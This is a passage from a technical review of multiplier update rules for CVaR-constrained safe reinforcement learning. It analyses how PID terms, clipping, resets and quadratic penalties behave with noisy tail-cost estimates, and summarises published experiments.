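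Sohrabi and colleagues also explain why momentum, which speeds up many other optimisation problems, makes multipliers oscillate. The usual (Polyak) form keeps a running step that is β times the last step plus α times the new signal. They prove that this equals νPI with

$$\nu = \beta, \qquad K_I = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}, \qquad K_P = -\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

For positive β the proportional gain is negative, so momentum raises λ faster when the violation is shrinking and more slowly when it is growing. Exponential averaging of the signal, discussed in the previous section, is the same rule with α = (1 − ρ)K_I. At ρ = 0.9 its proportional gain is −9K_I, which explains why it lowered the stability limit. Nesterov momentum, a common variant, never gives a positive proportional gain either. Of the methods tested on a small classification problem with known optimal multipliers, only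 νPI converged to them. Gradient ascent, both kinds of momentum and Adam did not.

In the fairness experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues tested νPI with noise by training a classifier on census data. Ten constraints required the same rate of positive predictions for every combination of race and gender. With ν = 0, the proportional term amplified the noise in the constraints and made the multipliers unstable, especially at larger K_P. With ν = 0.99, the multipliers were stable and settled faster than under the integral update, and training accuracy was 92.4% instead of 89%. The largest violation at the end of training was about 1.7% for all methods.

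Sohrabi and colleagues measured these constraints exactly, on the whole training set, once per epoch. The noise came from real changes in the model as it trained on random minibatches. A CVaR signal has that kind of noise plus estimation error, so ν = 0 should be harder to use there.

Smoothing reduces noise, but it also delays the proportional term, which must respond quickly to damp oscillations. The next table shows this for K_P = 0.4 and K_I = 0.04 in the linear model.

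| Proportional term | Noise it adds to λ | Swing left after one period | Period in iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 9% | 46 |
| ν = 0 | 2.4 | no oscillation | – |
| ν = 0.8 | 0.8 | 3% | 26 |
| ν = 0.95 | 0.4 | 10% | 37 |
| ν = 0.99 | 0.2 | 10% | 44 |

At ν = 0.95, the value in Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the term no longer reduces the swing per cycle, because its memory of about 20 iterations is too long for a 46-iteration oscillation. It still damps slower oscillations. With h = 0.01, K_I = 0.002 and no proportional term, 37% of a swing remains after one period of about 200 iterations. Adding K_P = 0.1 with ν = 0.95 cuts this to 7%. The memory therefore has to be short compared with the oscillation period, which limits how much of the CVaR noise the smoothing can remove.

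Sohrabi and colleagues advise starting with a large K_P and then searching over K_I. This suits their network-pruning experiments, where the signal was exact. With one constraint per layer and the same K_P of 8 for every layer, violations ranged from −1.7 to 0.1 percentage points, compared with −27.8 to −5.2 for the integral update. With a single constraint on the whole network, too large a K_P made training stop short of the limit. For CVaR, it is safer to start with a small K_P and raise it only until the oscillation stops.

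### The rectified derivative

Stooke and colleagues' derivative term keeps rises in cost and discards falls, so that it never slows an improvement. Engineers call this rectification. When the signal is noisy, it also creates a permanent penalty. Suppose the true cost is flat and the batch errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s. The difference between two batches has standard deviation √2·s, and the average of its positive part is

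$$\mathbb{E}\big[(n_k-n_{k-1})^+\big] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,s.$$

The derivative term therefore adds 3.4K_D to λ on average when s = 6.0, and 0.8K_D when s = 1.4. Skewed errors hardly change these averages, because the difference between two independent errors from the same distribution is always symmetric. For example, for the maximum of 50 exponential costs (ε = 0.02), the exact average is 6.9K_D and the Gaussian formula gives 7.2K_D.

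If λ* is larger than K_D·s/√π, the integral term can offset the extra penalty by settling at λ* minus that amount, which leaves the average CVaR unchanged. With λ* = 4, this works for K_D up to about 1.2 under the CVaR constraint and about 5 under the mean constraint. At K_D = 2 under the CVaR constraint, the derivative term alone adds 6.8, which is more than λ*. The integral term cannot go below zero to compensate, so without a proportional term, CVaR settles about 14 below the limit in the linear model, and the agent loses reward for safety that the constraint does not require. If the constraint is inactive, λ* is zero and the integral term cannot offset any of the extra penalty.

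Even when the offset is possible, it lags behind changes in s. Suppose s falls from 12 to 6 as the policy becomes safer, with K_D = 1 and K_I = 0.04. The average derivative penalty drops by 3.4, and the integral term can make up the difference only after positive signals add up to 3.4/0.04 = 85, which could mean 17 iterations with CVaR 5 above the limit.

Smoothing works much better for the derivative term than for the proportional term. With a moving average with coefficient 0.9 and a difference taken over 15 iterations, the extra penalty falls from 0.56K_D·s to about 0.12K_D·s, or 0.7K_D at s = 6.0. The response to a steady rise in cost is also 15 times as large as with a difference between neighbouring batches, so the unwanted penalty is about 70 times smaller for the same response. However, the term reacts about 16 iterations late, which is too slow to catch a sudden deterioration.

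At the start of training, the algorithm sets the previous cost to zero, so the first batch's full cost counts as an increase. In OmniSafe's code, with Stooke and colleagues' smoothing settings, that value stays at zero for the first 15 updates. A policy with a constant CVaR of 50 would therefore receive an extra penalty that climbs to about 40K_D. Setting the initial values to the first measured CVaR would avoid this.

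### Weighted-average PID

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, changed the integral term instead. They wanted to stop it growing too quickly when the first policies are unsafe, so they replaced the running sum by a weighted average,

$$I_{k+1} = I_k + w\,(\Delta_k - I_k), \qquad 0 < w \le 1.$$

On a Safety Gym task in which a car must reach goals under a cost limit of 25, ordinary PID often violated the limit and its reward was erratic. A proportional term alone gave poor reward. The weighted-average rule met the limit and earned good reward. That rule used expected cost as its input, although the algorithm's critic predicts a whole distribution of costs and could have supplied a CVaR.

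A weighted average forgets old violations, so it loses the main advantage of an integral term. The running sum stops moving only when the average signal is zero. The weighted average can settle at any violation and then contributes K_I times that violation to λ. With the rest of the loop as before, CVaR ends up

$$y = \frac{b\lambda^*}{h+b(K_P+K_I)}$$

above the limit, which is 3.3 for K_P + K_I = 1. Raising the gains shrinks this error but passes on more noise. Zhang, Lin and colleagues blame just such a steady error for the poor result of the proportional term alone, so their explanation does not account for the success of the weighted average.

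The printed algorithm also differs from the equation. It updates I by adding w(Δ − I)⁺, so the value can rise but never fall. If the experiments used that version, the rule was much more cautious than the equation implies. With a CVaR signal, the value of I would move gradually towards the highest estimate of the whole run, and a single unlucky batch would permanently raise the penalty.

### ADRC-Lagrangian

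Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) tries to estimate whatever pushes a system off course and to cancel it. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the multiplier in 2026. Their rule has two new parts. An observer estimates a "disturbance" that lumps together changes in the policy, noise and everything else the model omits. A reference path r(t) replaces the fixed limit d, starting at the current cost and descending smoothly to d. Writing x for the cost, the rule is

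$$\lambda = (k_p+\omega k_d)(x-r) + (k_d+\omega)(\dot x-\dot r) + \omega k_p\!\int (x-r)\,dt - \ddot r.$$

Here k_p and k_d are tuning constants and ω is the speed of the observer. This is a PID rule with target r(t), and a larger ω raises all three gains. The derivative term responds to decreases in cost as well as increases, so it adds no penalty when the cost is flat.

The rule beat both alternatives on mean episode cost. With PPO, it spent 42% of training in violation on a car-pushing task, compared with 62% for PID and 68% for the integral update. On a racing-car task, the figures were 47%, 72% and 81%. The spread between seeds was 11 to 25 percentage points. With DDPG, another policy algorithm, the racing-car result hardly changed, at 68% instead of 72% for PID.

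In an ablation on the racing-car task, the full rule violated the limit 33% of the time. This rose to 54% without the observer setting and 65% without the reference path, compared with 79% for PID. Reducing the tuning constant k_p from 1 to 0.1 and then 0.01 cut the violation rate from 70% to 33% and then 20%, but the same reductions in the other constant, k_d, tested with the policy algorithm TRPO, raised it from 29% to 38% and then 39%.

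The observer is the less promising part for CVaR. Zhang and colleagues prove that it estimates disturbances more accurately than an integral term does if ω exceeds a lower bound, but their analysis treats the cost as known. Errors in a CVaR estimate are measurement errors, which a fast observer amplifies. The derivative part alone passes on noise of √2·(k_d + ω)·s, or 8.5(k_d + ω) at s = 6.0.

The formula for the lower bound on ω makes this worse, because the bound grows with the largest ratio seen so far between a change in the cost's acceleration and a change in the cost. When noise dominates, the change in the cost is sometimes close to zero by chance, which inflates the ratio. For Gaussian noise with a flat true cost, the largest ratio typically reaches several hundred within 200 iterations, whatever the size of s. An implementation for CVaR would have to smooth or cap the ratio, or set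 ω by hand.

The reference path should carry over better, since it avoids a sharp reaction to an unsafe start without amplifying later noise. However, its starting slope is sensitive to noise if the code estimates it from two single batches. The slope's standard error is then 8.5 when s = 6.0. With a descent rate of 0.1 per iteration, an error of that size shifts the path by up to 31 after ten iterations. Starting with a slope of zero avoids this error.

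### Evidence from tail constraints

The nearest experimental test uses a constraint on the probability of an unsafe event. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes training a simulated car to follow another closely while keeping a minimum gap. The car had to keep that gap for 40 time steps with a probability of at least 90% in one setting and 99.9% in the other. Averaged over five runs, the PI rule met both thresholds without periodic oscillation and earned the most reward of the safe methods. A proportional rule with K_P = 12 missed the threshold, and one with K_P = 80 oscillated rapidly. The integral update oscillated at the 90% threshold.

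This supports PI control for a tail constraint, but the constraint estimates were much less noisy than a CVaR estimate from a PPO batch. Peng, Mu and colleagues used a traffic model to simulate 4,096 trajectories for each estimate. At a probability of 90%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the gain of 15 in their PI rule added noise of only 0.07 to λ. With 50 episodes, it would have added 0.64. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the proportional term, because the PI rule used K_I = 0.6 while the integral rule used K_I = 18, and the PI rule slowed or paused its integral term during large violations. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach on a real robot, which avoided a moving obstacle.

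No published experiment appears to compare PID with the integral update on a CVaR signal. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses the integral update on its CVaR estimate. Methods that constrain VaR also use the integral update. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to a quantile estimated from 100 trajectories. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024) changes only its step size, so that λ falls faster after an early overshoot.

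PID also does not correct bias in the CVaR estimate. As with the integral update, an estimate that is 0.9 too low leaves the true CVaR 0.9 above the limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) first corrects the estimate of expected cost, then applies Stooke and colleagues' rule unchanged.

The case for each term under a CVaR constraint therefore rests on the following.

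| Term | What the derivations imply for CVaR | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Useful at a small gain; K_P below about λ*/(4s) keeps its noise under a quarter of λ* | Mean cost in Safety Gym; a probability constraint with 4,096 trajectories per estimate |
| Rectified derivative | Adds a penalty that grows with s; use only with smoothing over many batches, or leave out | Mean cost, with smoothing |
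| Weighted-average integral | Leaves a lasting violation, so it should not replace the running sum | Expected cost, one task |
| ADRC observer | Amplifies estimation error, and noise can drive its automatic setting | Mean cost |
| ADRC reference path | Should carry over if its initial slope is zero | Mean cost |

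## Clipping, projection, resets and penalty terms

Most implementations limit how far the multiplier λ or the policy can move, whichever update rule they use for λ. In papers and code, "clipping" and "projection" refer to at least four different limits. In the table, Δ is the constraint signal, A_c is the cost advantage, r is PPO's probability ratio and κ is its clipping range.

| Limit | Formula | What it prevents | Side effect with a skewed tail signal |
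|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on λ | λ ← max(0, λ) | A negative λ, which would reward cost | Discards some decreases, which raises the average λ |
| Upper bound on λ | λ ← min(λ_max, λ) | Runaway growth of λ | Cuts the large increases that follow rare bad batches |
| Signal clipping | Δ ← max(−c, min(c, Δ)) | A large change in λ after one batch | Lowers the average signal, so CVaR settles above the limit |
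| Loss clipping | max(rA_c, clip(r, 1−κ, 1+κ)A_c) replaces rA_c | A large change in the policy after one batch | Slows the policy's response while λ keeps rising |

Clipping each change in λ at K_I·c has the same effect as clipping the signal at c.

### The upper bound on λ

Chow and colleagues keep λ between 0 and λ_max because their convergence proof needs a bound. The updates of the threshold η and of the policy both contain λ, so bounding λ also bounds the noise in those updates. The final policy satisfies the constraint if λ settles below λ_max, but may still violate it if λ settles at λ_max, where each update would raise λ further and the projection returns it to λ_max. Chow and colleagues call this a spurious fixed point, and their algorithm doubles λ_max whenever λ converges to λ_max.

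In the linear model with b = 0.5, h = 0.1 and λ* = 4, an upper bound of 3 on λ keeps CVaR permanently 5 above the limit. With a noisy signal, λ does not stay exactly at the bound, because every low estimate pulls it down for a while. A practical test for a bound that is too low is whether λ has touched it repeatedly while the average signal was positive.

A rough value for λ_max follows from the saddle-point condition. Suppose we know a safe policy with reward J_safe whose CVaR is ξ below the limit. At λ*, the optimal policy must do at least as well on the Lagrangian as this safe policy, so

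$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J^*-J_{\text{safe}}}{\xi}.$$

The reward of an unconstrained policy is at least J*, so it can replace J* in the inequality. If unconstrained training earns 30 and the safe policy earns 10 with a CVaR 4 below the limit (ξ = 4), λ* is at most (30 − 10)/4 = 5. The inequality assumes a global optimum, which PPO may not reach, and ξ is a noisy estimate, so λ_max should be well above this value.

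Setting λ_max near λ* reduces overshoot but keeps CVaR above the limit for longer at the start. In the earlier example with K_I = 0.1 and a starting CVaR 20 above the limit, λ peaked at 11.3 and CVaR fell to 14.0 below the limit. With λ_max = 6, CVaR fell only to 3.8 below the limit but stayed above it for 13 iterations instead of 8.

Such a tight bound is also risky when the signal is skewed. Suppose λ is 3.8, λ_max is 4.2 and K_I is 0.01. A batch whose CVaR estimate is 100 above the limit would raise λ by 1.0 without the bound, but clipping limits the increase to 0.4. The other 0.6 would have offset the decreases from twelve batches with signals of −5.

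Many implementations set no upper bound on λ. In OmniSafe, the bound is optional and off by default, according to the library's *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation page, although the PID version has a setting for the maximum penalty. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) assumes a bound in its theory, but its pseudocode applies only the floor at zero. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that a cap on λ stopped the oscillation of FOCOPS, another constrained method, on a running task, but that the cap made the constraint harder to satisfy.

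### Clipping the signal

Neither Chow and colleagues' algorithm nor CPPO clips the signal used to update λ. However, gradient clipping is routine for neural networks, and code that treats λ as another trainable parameter can easily clip its gradient too.

The earlier example in which 1% of episodes cost 500, with ε = 0.1, N = 50 and d = 50, shows the cost of doing this. The policy is exactly on the limit, and the signal averages zero: it is −50 in 60.5% of batches, +50 in 30.6% and +150 or more in the remaining 8.9%. Clipping at c = 50 turns every signal above 50 into 50, and the average becomes

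$$0.605\times(-50) + 0.395\times 50 = -10.5.$$

λ therefore drifts down although the policy has no safety margin. It stops drifting only when costly episodes have become common enough to bring the average clipped signal back to zero.

| Clipping level c | Average signal at a true CVaR of 50 | True CVaR where the loop settles |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10.5 | 68.8 |
| 100 | −6.0 | 58.1 |
| 150 | −1.6 | 51.7 |
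| none | 0.0 | 50.0 |

These values assume that K_I is small enough for λ to respond to the average signal. The signal cannot fall below −d, so the clip in this example cuts only high estimates.

Very tight clipping keeps only the sign of the signal, so the loop settles where the median CVaR estimate equals the limit d. For exponential costs and the worst 2% of episodes, this puts the true CVaR 15% above the limit, compared with 9% from the bias of the sorting estimate alone. For the Pareto costs, it is 66% above the limit instead of 13%. Clipping does the most damage when the tail is heaviest, which is also when large single updates look most alarming.

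An implementation can limit each change in λ without this bias by adding the cut-off part to the next batch's signal. With c = 50, for example, the update uses 50 of a signal of 150 and carries the other 100 forward. If the next signal is −50, the sum is 50, which is within the limit, so the update uses all of it. The two updates use a total of 100, the same as without clipping, but part of the first signal is applied one iteration late.

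### Clipping the policy loss

Loss clipping affects the policy update but does not change the signals summed in λ. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* clips only the policy's CVaR penalty, so the updates of λ and η still reflect "the true constraint geometry". It also sets an upper bound on λ.

The paper gives three reasons for changing CPPO's policy update:

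- Gradient estimates from whole episodes have high variance, so the reward term uses PPO with advantage estimates.
- A few extreme episodes can produce a very large penalty gradient when ε is small, and a large policy step can ruin performance.
- With thousands of simulated robots running in parallel, waiting for every episode to end is inefficient. The method cuts episodes off after T steps and adds a critic's prediction of the remaining return.

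Written in costs, with x for the excess of an episode's estimated cost over η, the printed penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r x,\,(1+\kappa)x\big)\big].$$

Training minimises this term, but its gradient vanishes once an action from a bad episode has become more than 1 + κ times as likely, which is when the penalty is most needed. The gradient does not vanish when the action has become much less likely, so the formula does not limit how far one extreme episode can push the policy. Dai and colleagues take the maximum for their cost term, as in the table above, so its gradient vanishes once r drops below 1 − κ. The printed minimum may be a mistake. In either version, r is 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so an extreme episode has its full weight in that step and clipping only affects later ones.

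Loss clipping does not shift the CVaR at which the loop settles, because λ still sums the full signal. But it can increase overshoot, since λ keeps rising while the clip slows the policy's response.

The critic's predictions are a greater concern for the constraint. If a robot has not fallen by step T, the critic assigns it the average outcome for the rest of its episode, which removes the unlucky outcomes that make up the tail. Suppose 1% of episodes cost 500, always after the cutoff and without warning, and the rest cost nothing. An exact critic would assign an expected cost of 5 to every episode, so the estimated CVaR at ε = 0.1 would be 5 instead of 50.

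The researchers compared the methods on a simulated four-legged robot, with ε = 0.25 and ten runs per method. Their method learned more slowly than PPO at first but ended with similar returns, while CPPO was unstable and slower to converge. This comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping, because CPPO lacked both the clip and the critic's predictions. In two of eight altered simulations, the policy trained with ε = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean and tail return. On a real robot climbing a ramp, the policy trained with ε = 0.25 succeeded in 70% of trials and PPO in 30%.

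These results are weak evidence of how λ behaves under noise. With 2,048 robots in parallel and one trajectory from each, the worst 25% contains 512 trajectories, about a hundred times as many as the worst 10% of a batch of 50. The limit also moves: expressed in terms of cost, each new limit is 0.3 times the current VaR plus 0.7 times the old limit. CVaR exceeds VaR whenever the tail has any spread, so a policy that has stopped improving always violates its limit. λ must then climb to λ_max and stay there, so the final penalty is a fixed setting.

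### Resetting λ to zero

In 2022, Gallego-Posada and colleagues proposed another remedy for overshoot, called dual restarts, which Sohrabi and colleagues also discuss. As soon as the measured constraint is strictly satisfied, the algorithm sets λ to zero. In game-theoretic terms, zero is the multiplier's best response to a policy below the limit. The reset removes the large λ left over from a long unsafe period, which would otherwise keep reducing reward to make the policy safer than the constraint requires.

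Sohrabi and colleagues object that the rule requires an exact test of whether the constraint holds. Sampling noise or rounding errors can make an active constraint look satisfied, and the policy may also satisfy it only briefly. In their small classification problem, resets caused unwanted swings in the multiplier of a constraint that was active at the solution.

CVaR estimates from small batches often trigger such false resets. For the exponential costs with ε = 0.1, 59% of batches give an estimate below the true CVaR, so a policy exactly on the limit would have its multiplier reset to zero in 59% of iterations. Larger batches hardly help, because even an unbiased estimate falls below the limit about half the time when the constraint is active.

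Batches without any tail event are the worst case. Let q be the probability that a batch triggers a reset. Between resets, λ grows by K_I times the positive signals, so its long-run average is

$$\bar\lambda = \frac{K_I\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^+]}{q}.$$

In the example of rare episodes with a cost of 500, a batch triggers a reset exactly when it contains no costly episode. When the CVaR is at its limit, q is 0.605 and the average positive part of the signal is 30.3. With K_I = 0.01, λ then averages 0.5, although the policy needs λ* = 4. The extra violation that follows raises λ only slightly. With b/h = 5, as in the linear model, the loop settles at an average λ of 0.8 and a true CVaR of about 66. The CVaR would be 70 without the constraint, so the resets cancel most of the constraint's effect.

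A more cautious rule would reset λ only when an upper confidence bound on CVaR is below the limit. With 50 episodes, ε = 0.1 and Safety Gym's default costs, the assumption-free bound discussed earlier is always 1,000, so this rule would never reset λ for any limit below 1,000.

### Quadratic penalties and Augmented PPO

Instead of resetting λ, augmented Lagrangian methods supplement it with a penalty on the squared violation. Dai and colleagues' Augmented PPO maximises

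$$J(\theta) - \frac{\mu}{2}\left[\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\lambda}{\mu}+\Delta(\theta)\Big)^2-\frac{\lambda^2}{\mu^2}\right],$$

where μ is the penalty factor and Δ(θ) is the measured violation plus the change in cost that PPO's clipped surrogate predicts for the new policy. The gradient gives cost a weight of

$$\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\mu\,\Delta(\theta)\big).$$

The penalty therefore starts to act before the policy reaches the limit. With λ = 4 and μ = 0.5, it starts at 8 below the limit. After the policy update, λ changes by μ times the measured violation, with a floor at zero, so μ is also the step size K_I.

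At the first gradient step on a batch, the weight equals the value that λ will have after its update, so the method starts like an integral update applied before the policy step. In later gradient steps, the weight falls as the predicted violation shrinks, which reduces overshoot. For example, if λ = 3, μ = 0.5 and the measured violation is 6, the weight starts at 6. Once the surrogate predicts a violation of 2, the weight is down to 4, whereas an ordinary multiplier would stay at 6 until the next batch.

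A pure quadratic penalty satisfies the constraint exactly only as μ goes to infinity. Dai and colleagues prove that with λ included, some finite μ is enough to give the modified problem the same solutions as the original. Near the solution, the violation is roughly (λ* − λ)/μ, so a larger μ brings the policy closer to the constraint limit.

They tested the method on eight tasks with constraints on mean cost. On the running task with an ant-like robot, it stayed close to the speed limit and earned a reward of 1,063, compared with 998 for the standard Lagrangian method. On a task where a point robot presses buttons, the rewards were 8.6 ± 7.3 and 6.6 ± 8.0, which are too uncertain to rank the methods.

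*PPO-EAL* also combines clipped PPO updates with exact quadratic penalties and avoids very large penalty factors. Its gear-assembly policy transferred from simulation to a real robot without further training, with more successful assemblies and lower peak contact force. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* pairs an augmented Lagrangian with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, and reports more stable training.

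### Why squaring a noisy violation adds bias

Suppose a policy is exactly on the limit, and its CVaR estimate is 6 too high in half the batches and 6 too low in the other half. The average violation is zero, but the average squared violation is 36, or 18 if only positive violations count. In general, for a signal with mean Δ and noise s,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta+n)^2\big] = \Delta^2+s^2.$$

Because s depends on the policy, the s² term affects training, which a constant would not. The penalty therefore also rewards policies whose tail estimates vary less. For exponentially distributed costs, s is proportional to CVaR, and the extra term pushes CVaR below the level that the constraint requires.

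A penalty term can also bias the weight on cost. If a method adds μ times the positive part of the estimated violation to λ, Gaussian noise with standard deviation s raises the average weight by μs/√(2π), or about 0.4μs, when the policy is exactly at the limit. With batches of 50 exponential costs, this bias is 2.4μ for the CVaR of the worst 10% and 0.6μ for the mean cost. As with the rectified derivative term, λ can offset the bias by settling lower, but only if λ* is large enough. In Augmented PPO, low estimates cancel high ones as long as the weight stays positive, so this bias is small until μs becomes comparable to λ.

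A large μ is harmful even without that bias. As μ grows, each policy update pushes the measured CVaR closer to the limit. An estimate that is 6 too high therefore pushes the true CVaR toward 6 below the limit, and one that is 6 too low lets it exceed the limit by 6. The policy then shifts with the estimation error in every batch.

Dai and colleagues' schedule for μ makes this likely with CVaR, because it multiplies μ by a constant factor whenever the measured violation exceeds 1/μ and never lowers μ. At μ = 0.1 the threshold is 10, which is less than two standard deviations when s = 6.0. Once μ passes about 1/s, or 0.17, ordinary noise triggers further increases, and if λ is above 1, low estimates can trigger them too. With mean cost, where s = 1.4, this growth starts near μ = 0.7. A CVaR version would need a cap on μ or a test that pools many batches.

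### CSPO's correction for sensitivity

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) separates the penalty strength from the step size of λ. Belouadah and colleagues argue that sharing one factor between them can make λ grow too aggressively in noisy problems. CSPO keeps the integral update with its own K_I and gives cost the weight

$$\lambda + a\,w\,\max(0,\Delta), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lVert\nabla\Delta\rVert^2}.$$

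In CSPO, the weight w is meant to make the correction a fraction a of the shortest parameter step that removes a violation Δ. To first order, that step is −Δ∇Δ/‖∇Δ‖². The correction is therefore smaller where the cost changes more steeply with the parameters, which prevents overshoot. It is zero when the measured constraint holds, so with exact measurements the solutions are the same as in the original problem.

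In PID terms, this is a proportional term that responds only to positive signals, with a gain that depends on the gradient. It uses the measured violation, so it inherits the bias of the positive part. If the optimiser carried out the full correction, a policy exactly on the limit would move about 0.4·a·s below it on average in each iteration. For s = 6.0, that is 0.7 with the a = 0.3 used in CSPO's navigation tasks and 2.0 with the a = 0.85 used in its locomotion tasks. Belouadah and colleagues also tried making a proportional to the measured violation. This brought no consistent gain in reward, and for CVaR it would make the correction grow with the square of a noisy estimate.

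The CSPO experiments covered nine tasks with a mean-cost limit of 25 and five seeds each. They also measured how many violations occurred and how many iterations a violation lasted.

| Task | Measure | PPO-Lagrangian | Augmented PPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | Duration | 7.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| | Number | 112 | 116 | 66 |
| Point robot, buttons | Duration | 5.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
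| | Number | 83 | 145 | 104 |
| Ant, speed limit | Duration | 14.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| | Number | 122 | 139 | 123 |

Augmented PPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on eight of the nine tasks but had more violations on four. CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine. So a quadratic penalty shortened violations more reliably than it prevented them. This fits the linear model, in which an active constraint with a noisy signal is above its limit about half the time.

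Belouadah and colleagues name noisy gradients as a limitation and leave noisy cost signals to future work. Both would matter with CVaR. Noise in the gradient inflates its squared length on average, which makes w too small. When no episode in the batch exceeds η, however, the gradient of CPPO's tail penalty is zero and w jumps to its maximum. CSPO clips w and averages it over past iterations, which limits the jump but also carries part of it into later iterations. After several batches without a tail episode, w would be near its maximum when the next costly episode occurred, so the correction would be strongest when the estimate was least reliable.

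## Testing a multiplier rule on a CVaR constraint

Most evidence on multiplier rules so far comes from formulas or from experiments on mean cost. Few published tests train agents under a CVaR constraint, and those usually change several parts of the algorithm at once, so it is hard to tell whether the multiplier λ caused a failure.

### CPPO and CVaR-CPO on three tasks

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Constrained Policy Optimization with Cantelli-Bounded Value-at-Risk*, trained CPPO, which learns a multiplier, and CVaR-CPO, which has none, with 30 seeds per task. The tasks were EcoAnt, in which a four-legged robot runs on a limited energy budget; PointGoal, a navigation task; and IcyLake, the small grid described earlier. The target was to keep the probability of an episode's cost exceeding the limit d at or below 0.02.

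| | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit d | 150 | 100 | 5.5 |
| Environment steps per update | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Updates per run | 5,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| CPPO: initial λ | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| CPPO: step size of λ | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| CPPO: proportional gain | 600 | 60 | 15 |
| CPPO: violation probability | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.354 |
| CVaR-CPO: violation probability | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.020 |

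CPPO missed the target on all three tasks, and CVaR-CPO missed it only on EcoAnt. Both methods constrain CVaR, which is stricter than constraining the violation probability in the table. If more than 2% of episodes have a cost above d, the CVaR of the worst 2% is also above d. But a policy with a violation probability of exactly 0.020 meets the target and still violates its CVaR limit, because every episode in its worst 2% has a cost above d.

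The batches were small for a 2% tail. If each of the 20 parallel EcoAnt environments finished one episode per update, the worst 2% would be 0.4 of an episode. In IcyLake, the goal is at least six moves from the start, so an update could contain at most about 166 episodes, and the worst 2% of those is about three.

On IcyLake, CPPO behaved like PPO without a constraint because the penalty gave the policy no usable gradient towards safety. This corresponds to a response b of about zero in the linear model, and no multiplier rule can correct it. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 combinations of proportional gain and step size, with five seeds each, and all of them ended with a violation probability between 0.32 and 0.37. Even driving λ to its upper bound changed neither this probability nor the reward. Multiplier collapse, in which λ falls to or near zero although the tail constraint is violated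 or active, is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Because the policy ignored λ, the three combinations that could have usefully compared PID control with the integral update alone (a proportional gain of zero) could not separate the rules. In the more informative EcoAnt runs, violations fell steadily as the gain rose to 600, reached a minimum of roughly twice the target, and increased again at gains of 1,200 or more, where the multiplier loop became unstable and the reward collapsed. This matches the linear model, in which a proportional term adds damping up to a point and then destabilises the loop. The runs are also direct evidence, though from only two seeds for most settings, that a proportional term can help with a CVaR signal.

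Several differences between the two algorithms prevent a clean verdict on the multiplier:

- CVaR-CPO's distributional critic can draw on more than the latest few episodes.
- CVaR-CPO restricts the size of every policy update by a different method from CPPO's.
- CPPO received a bonus for random actions and CVaR-CPO did not. Random actions can themselves cause costly episodes.
- The tested CPPO had a proportional gain and an upper bound on λ, which the original lacks.

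Tuning is unlikely to explain CPPO's worse results, because CPPO was the only method whose settings were chosen by a search. The tail fraction may matter more. In an April 2026 version of the work, Tangri and Calliess tested CPPO on IcyLake with ε = 0.05, five seeds and different tile costs. CPPO met the constraint on average in that test, but violations still occurred.

They also devised a way to measure how far a policy's violation probability wanders late in training. They divide the second half of a run into 12 blocks, compute the violation probability p_b in each block b, and subtract the variance that chance alone would produce:

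$$\text{jitter}^2 = \mathrm{Var}_b[p_b] - \mathrm{mean}_b\!\left[\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n_b}\right].$$

Here p̄ is the violation probability over the whole second half and n_b is the number of episodes in a block. With p̄ = 0.05 and 400 episodes per block, a frozen policy would show a standard deviation of 0.011. Subtracting this floor is sound, but each block on EcoAnt spans about 208 updates, so a swing with a period of 28 or 45 updates would mostly average out within a block. The measure detects slow drift but can miss the oscillations that a multiplier loop is most likely to produce.

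### When no tested setting reaches the limit

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested whether a CVaR limit of 25 for the worst 10% of episodes was attainable. On the Safety-Gymnasium task PointGoal1, none of the 16 configurations they tried, from four families of constraint methods, met the limit. As the penalties became stronger, reward fell towards zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. On the running task HalfCheetah, however, they swept seven fixed multipliers and found several policies within the limit that kept a return near 2,900.

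One of the four families updated λ from the CVaR of the ten most recent training episodes. The worst 10% of ten episodes is a single episode, so this estimate is the highest cost among the ten. For exponential costs with mean 10, it averages 29.3, compared with a true CVaR of 33.0, and its standard deviation is 12.4, twice that of an estimate from 50 episodes. The noise alone does not explain the failure, because methods that did not rely on this multiplier also failed.

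Short training may be part of the explanation. Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, and their PPO-Lagrangian agents on PointGoal1 ended with a return of 10.2 and a mean cost of 55. In the benchmark described next, PPO-Lagrangian trained for 35 million steps on the same task and reached a return of 22.8 and a mean cost of 25.5. A tail limit that looks unattainable after one million steps may be attainable with longer training.

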